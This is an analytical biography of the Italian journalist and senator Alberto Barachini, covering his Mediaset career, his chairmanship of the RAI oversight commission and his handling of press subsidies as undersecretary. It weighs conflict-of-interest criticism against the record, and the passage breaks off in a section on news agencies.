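# Alberto Barachini: from Mediaset journalist to Italy's undersecretary for publishing

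## How did Barachini go from Mediaset's newsrooms to the Senate?

Alberto Barachini, born in Pisa in 1972, is an Italian journalist and a senator for Forza Italia, the centre-right party that Silvio Berlusconi founded. Before politics he worked for almost two decades at Mediaset, Italy's largest private television group, which Berlusconi also founded. He entered the Senate in March 2018. From that July until October 2022 he chaired the parliamentary commission that oversees RAI, the state-owned broadcaster and Mediaset's main competitor. Since the autumn of 2022 he has been undersecretary for information and publishing in Giorgia Meloni's government, a junior post with powers delegated by the prime minister.

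Critics have objected throughout his time in these posts that a man who owed his career to Berlusconi's television group and his seat to Berlusconi's party should not supervise the group's rival or hand out public money to the press. The strength of that objection depends on how closely the group and the party were connected, and on what Barachini did in each.

### Mediaset, RAI and Forza Italia

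Berlusconi made his first fortune in property around Milan. By 1984 he owned three national television channels, Canale 5, Italia 1 and Rete 4. Mediaset now runs these channels, which earn their money from advertising. His family controls the group through a holding company, Fininvest. Bennewitz, in *Mediaset, da Vivendi segnali di pace a Berlusconi*, put Fininvest's stake at 41.7 per cent just before a shareholder vote on the 2018 accounts. The French group Vivendi then held 28.8 per cent, most of it through a trustee. The Berlusconis ran the company with less than half of the shares. Silvio's son Pier Silvio managed Mediaset and his daughter Marina chaired Fininvest.

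The Italian state owns RAI, which is funded by a licence fee and advertising, so it competes with Mediaset for advertisers as well as viewers. Parliament and the government choose most of its board. Italian parties have long treated senior jobs at RAI as theirs to share out.

Forza Italia is the youngest of the three. Berlusconi launched it in the winter of 1993–94, after corruption prosecutions had wrecked the old governing parties, and built it partly with managers from his advertising company. It won the March 1994 election. He was prime minister in 1994, from 2001 to 2006 and from 2008 to 2011. He merged the party into a larger one in 2009 and revived the old name in 2013.

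By the time Barachini joined Mediaset in 1999, Italians had been arguing about Berlusconi's conflict of interest (*conflitto d'interessi*) for five years. A government writes the rules on broadcasting licences and advertising limits, and it has a say in who runs RAI, Mediaset's chief competitor. As prime minister, Berlusconi therefore had power over both companies, while his family's group employed the journalists who covered him on three national channels. In the best-known episode, on a visit to Sofia in April 2002, Berlusconi accused the journalists Enzo Biagi and Michele Santoro and the comedian Daniele Luttazzi of misusing public television. RAI dropped all three men's programmes in the following months.

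Berlusconi's side replied that voters knew what he owned and elected him anyway. In a referendum in June 1995, voters also rejected a proposal to limit a private owner to one national channel. His side added that he held no management post at Mediaset while he governed. In 2004 his majority passed a law that lets members of the government own companies but not run them. Critics said the law did not address their complaint, which had always been about ownership.

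The issue persisted after Berlusconi died in June 2023. That October *Striscia la Notizia*, a satirical programme on a Mediaset channel, broadcast off-air remarks by Andrea Giambruno, a Mediaset presenter who was then Meloni's partner. Marina Berlusconi had to deny speculation that she had played a part in the revelations, according to ANSA's *Marina Berlusconi denies role in Meloni partner furore* (2023). The speculation may have been groundless, but many people found it plausible because the family that owned the channel was also behind a party in Meloni's coalition.

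### From Il Tirreno to Tgcom24

Most of what is on record about Barachini's journalism comes from the official CV published by the prime minister's office (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri). It is the only source for most of his job titles, the order in which he held them, and his prize. It gives the years he started at Il Tirreno and at Mediaset, but no dates for his promotions. The CV is probably reliable on titles, which former colleagues could easily contradict, and less so on how much each job mattered.

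Barachini graduated in modern literature from the University of Pisa with the highest mark, and in 1994 he began contributing to Il Tirreno, a daily newspaper of the Tuscan coast. He became a "professional journalist", a legal status in Italy for which candidates normally complete an 18-month traineeship and pass a state examination before joining the professional register. In 1999 he moved to Mediaset.

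His first job there was at TG4, the news bulletin of Rete 4. He rose to *caposervizio*, the head of a newsroom section, who assigns stories to reporters and edits their work. He also presented the bulletin and its regular review of the day's newspapers. As a correspondent he covered politics and general news in Italy and abroad, with assignments in Iraq, Albania, the United States, Tunisia, Bulgaria, Iceland, Germany and Spain. Luiss' *Alberto Barachini*, a short biography from a Rome university's journalism school, overstates his rank by describing him as leading TG4, whose director from 1992 to 2012 was Emilio Fede.

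Fede made no secret of his loyalty to Berlusconi, and TG4 was the most openly partisan of Mediaset's main bulletins. Under Italian law, the director is responsible for what a news outlet puts out, so Barachini did not set the bulletin's line, but he helped carry it out as an editor and on screen. His job titles don't show whether his own reports favoured Berlusconi.

In 2002 he won the Indro Montanelli journalism prize for a report on Albania after President Sali Berisha, who fell in 1997 when collapsing pyramid schemes set off an armed revolt. The prize's name is a little awkward for a Mediaset journalist, because Montanelli, one of the most admired Italian reporters of the twentieth century, had broken with Silvio Berlusconi. He founded the Milan daily *il Giornale*, which the Berlusconi family came to own, and left in January 1994 because he refused to make the paper serve Berlusconi's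 new party.

Barachini moved from TG4 to Newsmediaset, the group's in-house news agency, where he ran national and regional news. Such agencies supply footage and finished reports to several programmes, so his decisions affected news on more than one channel.

Barachini's last and most senior post at Mediaset was *caporedattore centrale*, or central editor-in-chief, of Tgcom24, the group's all-news channel. Despite the English title, the central editor of such a channel ranks below its director. The central editor coordinates the desks and decides with them what goes on air and when. Barachini's job covered both the channel's daily operations and its schedule of news programmes. Tgcom24 began broadcasting in November 2011, so he held the post within roughly his last six years at the company.

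He also kept appearing on screen, hosting the channel's morning and afternoon discussion programmes and "Checkpoint", a daily interview with a guest from politics, business or the arts. Mediaset Infinity's *Venerdì 12 gennaio* (2018), the 12 January episode on the group's streaming service, features the actor and dubbing artist Francesco Pannofino. Barachini also regularly questioned politicians in these years, shortly before joining them in Parliament. He has taught television journalism at several universities, including IULM and the Università Cattolica.

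### Into politics

Barachini moved from the newsroom to the Senate through Berlusconi himself. A headline in the right-leaning daily Libero introduced him as a former Tgcom journalist and Berlusconi's new head of communications. His official CV leaves this job out and goes straight from "Checkpoint" to the Senate, so it is unclear how long he held it or what it involved. The job bears more directly on the later objection than anything he did at TG4, because he would have worked for Berlusconi the politician rather than for a company Berlusconi's family controlled. In July 2018, within months of the election, Blitz Quotidiano's *Rai, Alberto Barachini eletto presidente della Commissione Vigilanza* described him as very close to Berlusconi, who had put his name forward for the chairmanship.

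Other Mediaset journalists had already moved to Forza Italia. In January 2014, Blitz Quotidiano reported, Giovanni Toti gave up his posts as director of TG4 and of Studio Aperto, Italia 1's news programme, to become the party's political adviser. Toti had been more senior at Mediaset than Barachini ever was. Journalists have entered Parliament with other parties too. Senato della Repubblica's *Senators by profession* lists 17 from several parties, including Barachini, in the legislature that opened in October 2022. The Mediaset recruits differed in that they moved from Berlusconi's company to his party, so they effectively still worked for him.

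In the general election of 4 March 2018, Barachini stood for the Senate in Lombardy, the region around Milan. Berlusconi led Forza Italia's campaign but could not be a candidate, because he had lost his seat and his eligibility after a 2013 conviction for tax fraud over Mediaset's purchases of film rights.

In 2018 Italy voted for the first time under an electoral law of November 2017. According to Città metropolitana di Milano's *Elezioni Politiche 2022*, the law combines two ways of winning a seat. In a single-member constituency, each coalition puts up one candidate, and whoever gets the most votes wins. In the larger multi-member constituencies, parties present short lists and win seats in proportion to their votes. Single-member constituencies supplied 116 of the 315 senators elected in 2018, lists supplied 193, and Italians abroad elected the remaining six.

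Both contests appeared on one ballot paper. Città metropolitana di Milano's *Fac Simile Scheda Senato Regione Lombardia Collegio Plurinominale 1 Collegio Uninominale 17*, a specimen from another part of Lombardy, shows the centre-right's single-member candidate, Daniela Garnero Santanchè, beside the lists of the parties that backed her, most of them with four names. Voters could not support her and also choose a rival coalition's list, and they could not choose among the candidates on a list. The party's seats went to its candidates in the printed order.

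Barachini won one of these list seats. Brief accounts of his career can leave this unclear because they place him in "Lombardy 02", the name of both a single-member and a multi-member constituency. *Risultati Elezioni Politiche e Regionali 4 marzo 2018* (Marino, 2018), compiled from Interior Ministry and parliamentary data, includes results for the Milan area and lists Maria Cristina Cantù, another centre-right candidate, as the winner of the single-member seat. Barachini must therefore have won his seat in the multi-member constituency.

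A single-member candidate has to beat named opponents in a particular place, while a list candidate depends on the party's total vote and his position on the list. The party leadership decides that position, and in Forza Italia in 2018 the leadership was Berlusconi. Most senators were elected from lists, so there was nothing irregular about Barachini's election, but he came to Parliament without a local following of his own, and the founder of his former employer had the last word on whether he got a winnable place.

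Barachini entered the Senate with a weakened party. Forza Italia took 14 per cent of the national vote for the lower house, against 17.4 per cent for its ally the Lega, and in Lombardy the Lega had twice Forza Italia's share, by Marino's provisional figures. The centre-right came first but fell short of a majority, and the Lega then formed a government with the Five Star Movement, an anti-establishment party. ANSA (2018) described Forza Italia as an opposition party when it reported Barachini's election as commission chairman in July. He also sat on the Senate's committee for public works and communications, whose remit includes television.

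He was re-elected on 25 September 2022, again from the lists. Marino (2022), in *Risultati Elezioni Politiche 25 settembre 2022*, provisionally records him as a winner in two Lombard constituencies, of which he could keep only one. A month before the vote, SaronnoNews' *Forza Italia dà il benservito al senatore Caliendo* (2022) reported that he was second on one of the lists, behind Licia Ronzulli. His place on the list again mattered, because Ronzulli won the single-member seat of Como and the list seat could pass to the next candidate. Berlusconi returned to the Senate at the same election, as the member for Monza.

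## What did he do as chairman of the commission that oversees RAI?

The RAI oversight commission (Commissione di vigilanza Rai) has 40 members from both houses of Parliament. It works mainly through resolutions, which need at least 21 votes and give directives to RAI's management, but it does not run the broadcaster. It also questions RAI's executives and government ministers at hearings and gives an opinion on RAI's service contract, the agreement with the government that lists the broadcaster's public duties.

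Before elections, the commission writes the rules for RAI's campaign coverage. Early in his chairmanship, Barachini presented one such set of rules to the members as rapporteur, Commissione di vigilanza Rai's *Disposizioni di attuazione della disciplina in materia di comunicazione politica* (2018), for a regional vote in Abruzzo. AGCOM, the independent communications regulator, writes the rules for private broadcasters under the law cited in its *Delibera 300/22/CONS* (2022). The commission therefore had no authority over Mediaset. A chairman who wanted to help his old employer could do so only through RAI, by weakening it or influencing who ran it.

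The commission's strongest power is its veto over the choice of RAI's president. The board chooses a president from among its own members, but the appointment takes effect only if two-thirds of the commission, 27 of its 40 members, approve it. A government with fewer than 27 seats on the commission has to bargain with at least part of the opposition.

The chairman runs the sittings and rules on whether a proposal is admissible. He writes to RAI on the commission's behalf and usually opens the questioning at hearings. He settles the agenda with a bureau in which every party group has a seat. He has one vote and no say over programmes or staff, and he cannot force RAI's board to obey a resolution. Blitz Quotidiano explained in 2018 that the post goes to the opposition by parliamentary custom.

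### The objection of July 2018

The commission elected Barachini chairman on 18 July 2018, on the third ballot, with 22 votes. The Five Star Movement had fought Forza Italia hard over the post, and he was not among the candidates it had suggested, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Berlusconi preferred Barachini, a newcomer with few enemies by comparison, to Maurizio Gasparri, a former communications minister. Critics regarded the 2004 broadcasting law that bears Gasparri's name as a gift to Mediaset.

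That did not reassure Usigrai, which represents RAI's journalists, or the national journalists' federation FNSI. In a statement that Blitz Quotidiano's *La foglia di Fico sulla Rai* quoted, they called the election the "institutionalisation of the conflict of interest" and said that giving the post to a former Mediaset employee was unprecedented. They also suspected a trade among all the main parties, because Parliament was choosing members of RAI's board at the same time. Gianluigi Paragone, who led the Five Star members of the commission, said he hoped the new chairman would not serve Mediaset's interests.

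"I hope my activities will be judged on merit," Barachini replied, according to ANSA. The request was reasonable, but it only partly answered the unions' complaint. They objected to the appointment itself because of where he had worked and who had chosen him, which good conduct afterwards could not change.

### Two votes on Marcello Foa

The first test came within two weeks, over the choice of RAI's president. The League and the Five Star Movement, then governing together, wanted Marcello Foa, a Eurosceptic journalist who had once run the foreign desk at *il Giornale* and had shared a false story about Hillary Clinton attending satanic dinners. The government made its preference public on 27 July, before RAI's board had voted. A letter to the board members, published by FNSI, called this a particularly serious breach of the broadcaster's independence.

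The board appointed Foa on 31 July. The next day he got 22 votes in the commission, five fewer than he needed, and one member cast a blank ballot. The seven members from the centre-left Democratic Party (PD) and the two from Free and Equal (LeU), a small left-wing party, were in the room but did not vote. Bassani (2018), in *La Vigilanza Rai boccia la nomina di Marcello Foa*, reported that six of Forza Italia's seven members did not vote either. Bassani did not name the seventh, who did vote and could have been Barachini or any of the other six.

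Forza Italia, Berlusconi's party, had blocked a man who used to work for the Berlusconi family's newspaper. One cynical explanation, which Blitz Quotidiano took from the commentator Cesare Lanza, was that the party was waiting to hear how many senior jobs at RAI it would get in return for its votes.

On 7 August Barachini, with the agreement of all the party groups, wrote to the board to press for a new appointment. By mid-September RAI still had no president, and the governing parties proposed a resolution directing the board to appoint one "without limitations" from among all the directors except the chief executive, which meant it could choose Foa again. PD argued that it could not, because the commission had already rejected him and its opinion was binding.

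Barachini had to decide whether the proposal was admissible, and lawyers had given the commission conflicting opinions. On 19 September he ruled that the proposal was admissible. According to the minutes from the Senato (2018), he cited three cases, from 2003, 2009 and 2014, in which a Senate committee had backed a nominee without reaching two-thirds. Each time the government resubmitted the same name, and the committee approved it.

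He then turned to the history of the commission's rule. In November 2004 Claudio Petruccioli, then the commission's chairman, proposed that a failed vote should lead to a "new nomination", explaining that he wanted to prevent two votes on the same person. He dropped the proposal after a long debate. The version adopted in April 2005 only requires the chairman to inform the economy minister and the board of the result. Petruccioli said at the time that the same candidate could be put forward again.

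This history is good evidence for Barachini's reading, since the commission had considered a ban and dropped it. The three Senate cases are weaker evidence because they concerned names that a government had sent to Parliament, whereas RAI's board makes its own choice. The PD deputy Antonello Giacomelli objected that precedents counted for little with a post meant to stand above the parties. Federico Fornaro of LeU complained that every group had backed the letter of 7 August and could also have backed a resolution that simply told the board to hurry. He and a colleague proposed deleting the words "without limitations", but the majority refused.

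Forza Italia had by now changed sides. Berlusconi had met Matteo Salvini, the League's leader, and had reportedly received assurances about Mediaset, according to ANSA's *Foa legitimacy risk says RAI union*, which gave no details. The party may also have switched in return for an electoral deal. Blitz Quotidiano's *Marcello Foa, il cda Rai lo rinomina presidente* reported that the League and Forza Italia had agreed to run joint candidates in the coming local elections, and a PD senator had already complained in the commission that regional elections were part of the bargain. Luigi Di Maio, the Five Star leader, denied any secret deal. He said in Blitz Quotidiano's *Rai* that his movement gave "guarantees to no one", which is stronger evidence about his own party than about Salvini.

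The board chose Foa again on 21 September. Four days later Usigrai warned the commission and the speakers of both houses that a second vote might be illegitimate. The commission still voted on 26 September, after questioning Foa at a hearing that Forza Italia had requested. He got exactly the 27 votes he needed, with three against, one blank and one void. PD did not take part. Blitz Quotidiano calculated that the parties in favour had 30 votes, so at least three of their members did not support him.

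The ballot was secret, so nobody outside the commission can check how Barachini voted, but he probably voted for Foa, as his party did. Foa had no votes to spare, so one invalid ballot would have overturned the result. Davide Faraone, who led the PD members, said some ballots lacked the required wording and asked Barachini to let him see them, The Local reported, but Foa kept the job.

Barachini's ruling of 19 September helped Berlusconi more than any other decision he made as chairman, because it allowed Berlusconi's bargain with Salvini to go through. It was also a defensible reading of the rules. A loyal party man and an impartial chairman could both have ruled as he did, so the Foa case doesn't show which he was. Any assurances about Mediaset would have come from Salvini, not the commission.

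### Foa's second job and the right to be consulted

In January 2019 RAI's board also made Foa president of Rai Com, the group's commercial subsidiary. PD and the Five Star Movement each drafted a resolution against the double role. Barachini ruled that the commission could vote on the Five Star text whether or not PD's passed, and it voted on both on 19 June 2019. PD's failed, with 8 votes for, 9 against and 14 abstentions. The Five Star text, which called on Foa to leave Rai Com at once and on the board to remove him in any case, passed by 21 to 9 with 4 abstentions, according to Commissione di vigilanza Rai's *Seguito dell'esame delle proposte di risoluzione «Sul doppio incarico di Marcello Foa»* (2019).

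RAI's chief executive, Fabrizio Salini, had defended the appointment as lawful, and Foa had given up the pay. According to the resolution, the appointment broke RAI's statute, which allows the board to give its president only certain duties. Forza Italia abstained, and its spokesman, Giorgio Mulè, said the governing parties should show clearly where each stood. The League voted against its coalition partner. Blitz Quotidiano's *Rai, Vigilanza boccia il doppio incarico del presidente Foa* described the vote as the start of a new majority of PD and the Five Star Movement, which did form a government together that September.

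Mediaset had no obvious stake in the outcome. Barachini's role was procedural, and he was fairly accommodating. He arranged a full transcript of the sitting, which the commission normally kept only for hearings. He also agreed to pass on the PD's request for live television coverage of all sittings to the speakers of both houses.

A few weeks later Forza Italia proposed a resolution of its own, on appointments under RAI's new industrial plan. The plan created directors for each programme genre, and Mulè wanted RAI to consult the commission before naming any. Fornaro asked whether anyone had checked that the proposal was admissible. Barachini answered that it fell within the commission's power to issue directives (minutes, Camera dei deputati, 2019).

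The commission approved the resolution unanimously, Blitz Quotidiano reported. There was reason to worry about it, since a party with close ties to RAI's competitor was asking for a say in who would run RAI's programmes, and the delay alone could be a nuisance to management. But all the parties wanted to be consulted, including those that distrusted Mediaset most.

### Meloni's complaint and Fedez's

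In February 2021 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, formed a government with the support of nearly every party. Forza Italia joined it, but Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy stayed out. Barachini had been elected chairman in 2018 under the custom of giving the post to the opposition, but he kept it when his party entered the government.

During the Senate's confidence debate, Meloni accused RAI of cutting to advertisements while her party's Senate leader, Luca Ciriani, was explaining why it would vote against Draghi. Barachini looked into it and found that RAI had been moving the broadcast from one channel to another. He concluded that this showed "a serious lack of institutional sensitivity" but was not censorship. He added that because the majority was so broad, RAI had to give room to every voice, especially dissenting ones, according to Blitz Quotidiano's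 *Giorgia Meloni*. It was a sensible position for a chairman from the governing side, and it carried little political risk for him, since Meloni was also Forza Italia's ally in regional and local politics.

Barachini was more cautious with the rapper Fedez. At the 1 May concert in 2021, live on Rai 3, Fedez attacked the League for blocking an anti-discrimination bill and read out anti-gay remarks by its politicians. He said that RAI had tried to silence him beforehand. When RAI denied it, he published a recording of a phone call in which he was urged to "adapt to a system", The Local reported. The commission questioned Franco Di Mare, the director of Rai 3, who accused Fedez of manipulating the facts. Fedez then asked for a hearing too.

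Barachini left the decision on whether to hear Fedez to the commission's members. Road TV Italia's *Fedez scrive alla Rai chiedendo di essere ascoltato in commissione Vigilanza* reported that he wrote back inviting Fedez to send a written statement with any facts that were not already public. He explained that the commission did not normally hear outsiders about alleged breaches of RAI's duties, because RAI alone answered for those. PD's group leader and Faraone, by then in another party, wanted to hear Fedez, and even the League was willing if the rules allowed it. Primo Di Nicola of the Five Star Movement feared the commission would become a court of inquiry in which everyone mentioned at a hearing could demand a reply.

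The rules probably did not stop the commission from hearing Fedez. A later chair said they let it invite anyone whose role, training or experience could help it (Commissione di vigilanza Rai, 2023). Barachini based his argument on practice, and the effect was uneven because Di Mare had put RAI's side in person, while Fedez had to prove that he had something new to add. When RAI later filed a criminal complaint against Fedez over the recording, the League was still saying that it would hear him, according to Blitz Quotidiano, so he had evidently not yet appeared. Barachini's caution, if it protected anyone, protected RAI from an awkward hearing.

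### Who should speak on talk shows?

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Italian talk shows booked guests who defended Moscow's position or blamed NATO for the war, and RAI paid some of its regular commentators. Barachini wanted rules on commentators, and the commission began work on a resolution. Commissione di vigilanza Rai's *Proposta di risoluzione sulla presenza di commentari ed opinionisti all'interno dei programmi* (2022) is a revised draft from that May.

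Under the draft, RAI would invite only commentators with proven competence in the subject, including on programmes that outside companies made for it. It would rotate them so that no one person or position dominated, and would prefer unpaid guests and disclose any exceptions. Programmes would stop seeking out ever more extreme opinions to provoke arguments. RAI would also moderate comments on its websites and social media accounts and, as its service contract already required, set up a permanent unit to counter false news.

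Carlo Bartoli, president of the Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, said that choosing guests was central to a journalist's work. He argued that neither Parliament's committees nor the company should do it, according to L'Indipendente's *Il Copasir ha messo sotto indagine gli invitati “filo-russi” nei talk show* (2022). Vincenzo Vita, a left-wing politician who has long written about the media, conceded that many talk shows were staged brawls. But he worried in Blitz Quotidiano that people were calling anyone who departed from the official line a Putin supporter, even the Pope.

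Barachini defended the idea at a hearing with Carlo Fuortes, RAI's chief executive, on 4 May. He said that a policy on guests fell within the commission's duty to guide RAI. He also pointed out that Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, was looking into Russian disinformation, and that Fuortes himself had spoken in favour of unpaid guests. Fuortes agreed that journalists should not be paid for appearing. But he warned that the line between such rules and censorship was thin, and said the real problem was using talk shows to cover serious subjects (Commissione di vigilanza Rai, *Audizione dell'Amministratore delegato della RAI*, 2022).

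Fuortes and Bartoli seem right about the draft's main weakness. Producers can sensibly require "proven competence" of their guests, but a resolution would have let politicians complain that a particular guest lacked it. The draft would also have bound only RAI, though it was Mediaset's Rete 4 that had broadcast a much-criticised interview with Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, three days before the hearing. Blitz Quotidiano's *Rai talk show, gli ospiti si pagano!* remarked that guests whom RAI did not pay might go to the competition. Still, the commission had no power to regulate Mediaset's guests, and support for ending payments to commentators extended well beyond Forza Italia.

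The resolution was still under discussion on 4 May, and it is unclear whether the commission ever adopted it. According to the same article, RAI's directives to its presenters did not forbid payments to guests. This doesn't show whether the resolution was adopted, since the draft stated only a preference.

### RAI's governance and its transmission towers

In 2021 the commission opened an inquiry into how RAI is governed, with Barachini as one of its rapporteurs. Commissione di vigilanza Rai's *Bozza del documento conclusivo dell'indagine conoscitiva sui i modelli di governance* (2022), a draft from February 2022, describes the aim as finding ways to strengthen public broadcasting, taking into account other European countries and changes in the audiovisual market. The inquiry ended in August 2022, a month before the general election and a poor time for reform, and the two-thirds rule remained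 in place. Commissione di vigilanza Rai's *Parere vincolante per la nomina del Presidente del Consiglio di amministrazione* (2024) shows that the board's choice of Simona Agnes as president went before the commission for the same binding opinion in October 2024.

Mediaset had more to gain from a less famous matter, the future of RAI's transmission network. RAI owned about 65 per cent of Rai Way, the listed company that runs the network. In February 2022 Draghi's government issued a decree that let RAI cut its stake to 30 per cent. Fuortes told the commission on 4 May that one option was to merge the two main operators of broadcasting towers, Rai Way and EI Towers. Mediaset held 40 per cent of EI Towers, so a merger would have made RAI and Mediaset partners in the network that both depended on.

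This was a good opportunity for Barachini to use the chair to help Mediaset, his old employer. Instead, he held hearings with the minister, the head of Rai Way and then Fuortes. On 6 April the commission adopted a resolution setting conditions for any reduction in RAI's stake, and Fuortes accepted that the proceeds should go into developing and modernising RAI. Valeria Fedeli of PD, no ally of Mediaset, praised the resolution for its precision.

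Barachini's other questions on 4 May also make him look more like he was defending RAI than serving its rival. He passed on the unions' fear that taking the licence fee off electricity bills would endanger public broadcasting, and asked what had become of the late-night regional news that RAI had cut. He also asked who had authorised Gennaro Sangiuliano, the director of the news bulletin TG2, to speak at a Brothers of Italy convention. Daniela Santanchè, a member of that party, protested that the commission was straying from its job. Barachini replied that they often disagreed about the commission's role.

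In these cases he made no decision that plainly put Mediaset's interests ahead of RAI's, though this doesn't rule out favours in private. The tower companies had not merged when he left the chair in October 2022.

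## What has he done as undersecretary for information and publishing?

Meloni's cabinet named Barachini undersecretary on 31 October 2022, one of 39 junior appointments that day, according to ANCE's *Nomina del Sottosegretari di Stato* (2022). He took the oath on 2 November, and on 25 November Meloni signed the decree delegating powers to him.

Three days before the appointment, *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, a daily that has opposed Berlusconi since its launch in 2009, ran a headline saying that Berlusconi also wanted the publishing brief and was imposing a Mediaset man to run the subsidies. Barachini had faced the same objection in 2018, when he asked people to judge his work, but the new job involved public money. La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana's *La guerra nel centrodestra per il controllo dei media*, an opinion piece, later described the post as Forza Italia's "golden share" in media policy and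 linked it to Mediaset's economic interests. The party had already held the post under Draghi, through Barachini's predecessor, Giuseppe Moles.

The decree in the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2022) puts him in charge of the government's public information campaigns, publishing policy and copyright. He supervises SIAE, the society that collects royalties for Italian authors and publishers. He also directs the Department for Information and Publishing, which administers press subsidies and signs agreements with news agencies and RAI. The agreements with RAI are separate from its service contract, which another ministry signs.

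Digital innovation went to a different undersecretary, Alessio Butti. Barachini also has no authority over the rules for commercial television, so he cannot change Mediaset's licences or advertising limits. If he wanted to help the company from this office, the obvious way would be through grants.

### The programme of November 2022

Barachini presented his programme to the Chamber of Deputies' culture committee on 29 November 2022. In *Audizione del Sottosegretario con delega all'editoria* (2022), he said that newspapers and magazines had earned €4.4 billion in 2010 and only about €2 billion in 2020. The state already paid direct subsidies, about €90 million for 2021, mainly to papers published by cooperatives and non-profit bodies. It also gave the wider industry tax credits and grants, including €60 million a year towards the cost of paper.

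Parliament had also created an "extraordinary fund" under Draghi, with €90 million for 2022 and €140 million for 2023. Barachini promised to implement its measures and find a lasting arrangement for the news agencies. He also wanted to revive a scheme that paid for newspaper subscriptions in schools, which few schools had joined during the pandemic. He said future aid should depend on real progress by the companies that received it.

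Vincenzo Vita, the left-wing media critic, called the speech slow going with a nasty surprise. In an article reproduced in Blitz Quotidiano's *Editoria in crisi, i tormenti di Barachini*, he wrote that it mostly continued Moles's policies. Daily sales had fallen from 5 million copies to 1.25 million, and Vita wanted a plan for the end of print, which he expected between 2030 and 2032, though he admitted this was a lot to ask of a first hearing. He was also relieved that the idea of cutting subsidies to the weakest papers seemed to have been dropped.

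Vita was right about the continuity. Draghi's government had divided up the whole €90 million for 2022 in a decree of 28 September, a month before Barachini took office. His job was to write the detailed rules and pay the money out.

### How much went to television?

The nasty surprise in that decree was €35 million for investment in technology, which Vita said was for broadcasters. He thought it helped explain why Forza Italia was so keen on a post with no authority over commercial television. But newspapers, magazines and news agencies could also apply. L'Indipendente's *Contributo innovazione* (2024), which criticised the scheme as aid to the dominant media, put the share for newspapers and magazines at €7.5 million, so broadcasters could have received at most €27.5 million.

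The division of the 2023 money is better evidence about Barachini because it took place while he was in office, though he did not decide it alone. According to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, the prime minister or the undersecretary divides the fund by a decree agreed with three ministries, after consulting the unions. The 2023 figures come from application rules issued by the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri (2024).

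| Purpose | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed copies sold | €28m | €60m |
| Hiring and permanent contracts | €12m | €15m |
| Technology | €35m | €55m |
| Remainder (newsstands in 2022) | €15m | €10m |
| Total | €90m | €140m |

Television and radio companies got €45 million of the €55 million for technology in 2023, and the press and news agencies got €10 million. This raised the broadcasters' allocation by at least €17.5 million, but their share of the whole fund hardly changed, from at most 31 per cent to 32 per cent.

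According to a later decree from the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri (2025), radio's share was €10 million, which leaves up to €35 million for television. The division by category doesn't show how much of this Mediaset received. The European Commission, which has to approve such aid, describes the payments as grants of up to 70 per cent of a company's 2023 spending on technology. Even a large part of €35 million would be small for a group with revenues in the billions, but it would still be public money that a former employee had helped to allocate.

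Aid of this kind predates Forza Italia's undersecretaries. In 2020 a government of the Five Star Movement and the centre-left began giving companies a tax credit worth half of what they spent on advertising in the press and on private television and radio, but not on RAI. Draghi's government continued the credit at €90 million a year. The credit looks at least as useful to Mediaset as the technology grants.

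### The quarrel with small publishers

In November 2023 associations of cooperative, Catholic and other non-profit publishers accused the government of favouring the big newspapers at their expense. Sabato Sera's *Editoria, colpo di mano del Governo* set out their case. The paper had a stake in the dispute because a journalists' cooperative in Imola publishes it.

The immediate cause was the extraordinary fund's payment to publishers of ten cents for each printed copy sold in 2022. The original decree excluded no one, so the non-profit papers expected to receive the money too. In late summer 2023, a new decree excluded papers that already received direct subsidies.

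The exclusion mattered because the payment had a ceiling of €28 million, enough for 280 million copies. If publishers claimed for more copies, the rate per copy would fall for everyone. At the sales Vita cited, daily newspapers alone would have sold about 450 million copies in a year, so each excluded paper probably left more money for the others. A weekly selling 10,000 copies lost at most about €50,000 a year, which is little to a national daily but could pay for a junior reporter.

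Sabato Sera contrasted this with the aid to large groups. RCS, the publisher of *Corriere della Sera*, received €16.7 million for 2020 to 2022 and made a €50 million profit in 2022 alone. Gedi, which the Agnelli-Elkann family controlled, received €16.4 million over two years. Even *Il Fatto Quotidiano*, which tells its readers every day that it takes no public funding, received €566,000.

These figures are less damaging to Barachini than they look. More than two-thirds of RCS's money was for 2020 and 2021, before he took office. Sabato Sera also attributed the refunds for paper and distribution to the extraordinary fund, but that fund's €90 million for 2022 included nothing for either. RCS was not an obvious ally of Mediaset either, since its controlling shareholder, Urbano Cairo, also owns the rival channel La7. However, the Berlusconi family did have an interest in press subsidies, because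 Fininvest controls the magazine publisher Mondadori.

Barachini's testimony a year earlier suggests that the government could defend the exclusion as a reasonable way to keep some of the new money for other publishers. During the pandemic, the state had guaranteed papers on direct subsidies at least the amount they received for 2019 and had relaxed their sales requirement. Other publishers had no such guarantee.

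But the guarantee took no account of rising costs. Giovanna Barni, who led an association of cooperatives, said the price of newsprint had more than doubled. The decree on the payment (Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, 2023) cites the law behind the fund, whose aims include new technology, jobs for young professionals and support for the demand for information. A cooperative can serve any of these as well as a listed company can. The associations were right that the government treated them worse, although it did not take away their existing subsidies to pay the big papers.

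They also objected to an article in the budget bill that would have let the government regulate press subsidies without a new law each time. Roberto Paolo, president of a federation of independent publishers, called this a power grab at the limits of the constitution and appealed to the president of the Republic. He added that Barachini had not met his federation in a year, despite repeated requests.

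Small publishers had particular reason to worry about this. A law from the time of Vito Crimi, a Five Star undersecretary, was due to phase out the direct subsidies. His successors all said that Parliament should repeal the law, but they only postponed it, most recently to 2025. Annoying the government was risky for a paper that depended on a postponement every year, and the bill would have increased that dependence.

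Direct subsidies to newspapers continued. L'Indipendente's *È stata stanziata una nuova pioggia di finanziamenti pubblici per i giornali* (2024) reported €82.4 million for 189 papers for 2022. The largest sums went to *Dolomiten*, a German-language daily in South Tyrol, and to two Catholic papers, *Famiglia Cristiana* and *Avvenire*. In the first instalment for 2023, 139 papers shared €46.6 million, according to L'Indipendente's *Nuova pioggia di fondi pubblici per i giornali* (2024), and the same three papers each got half of their 2022 totals.

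Barachini kept the subsidies for small newspapers but gave these papers little of the new money. Payments for printed copies, which favour papers with large sales, more than doubled in the 2023 allocation.

### News agencies, newsstands and local television

Barachini made the clearest change in the part of the programme that dealt with news agencies. Italian ministries buy news services from these agencies, and the state is an important customer for the smaller ones. The contracts dated from a tender in 2017, and governments had extended them several times. Barachini told the committee that he wanted to reconcile a variety of sources, competition between agencies and their financial stability.

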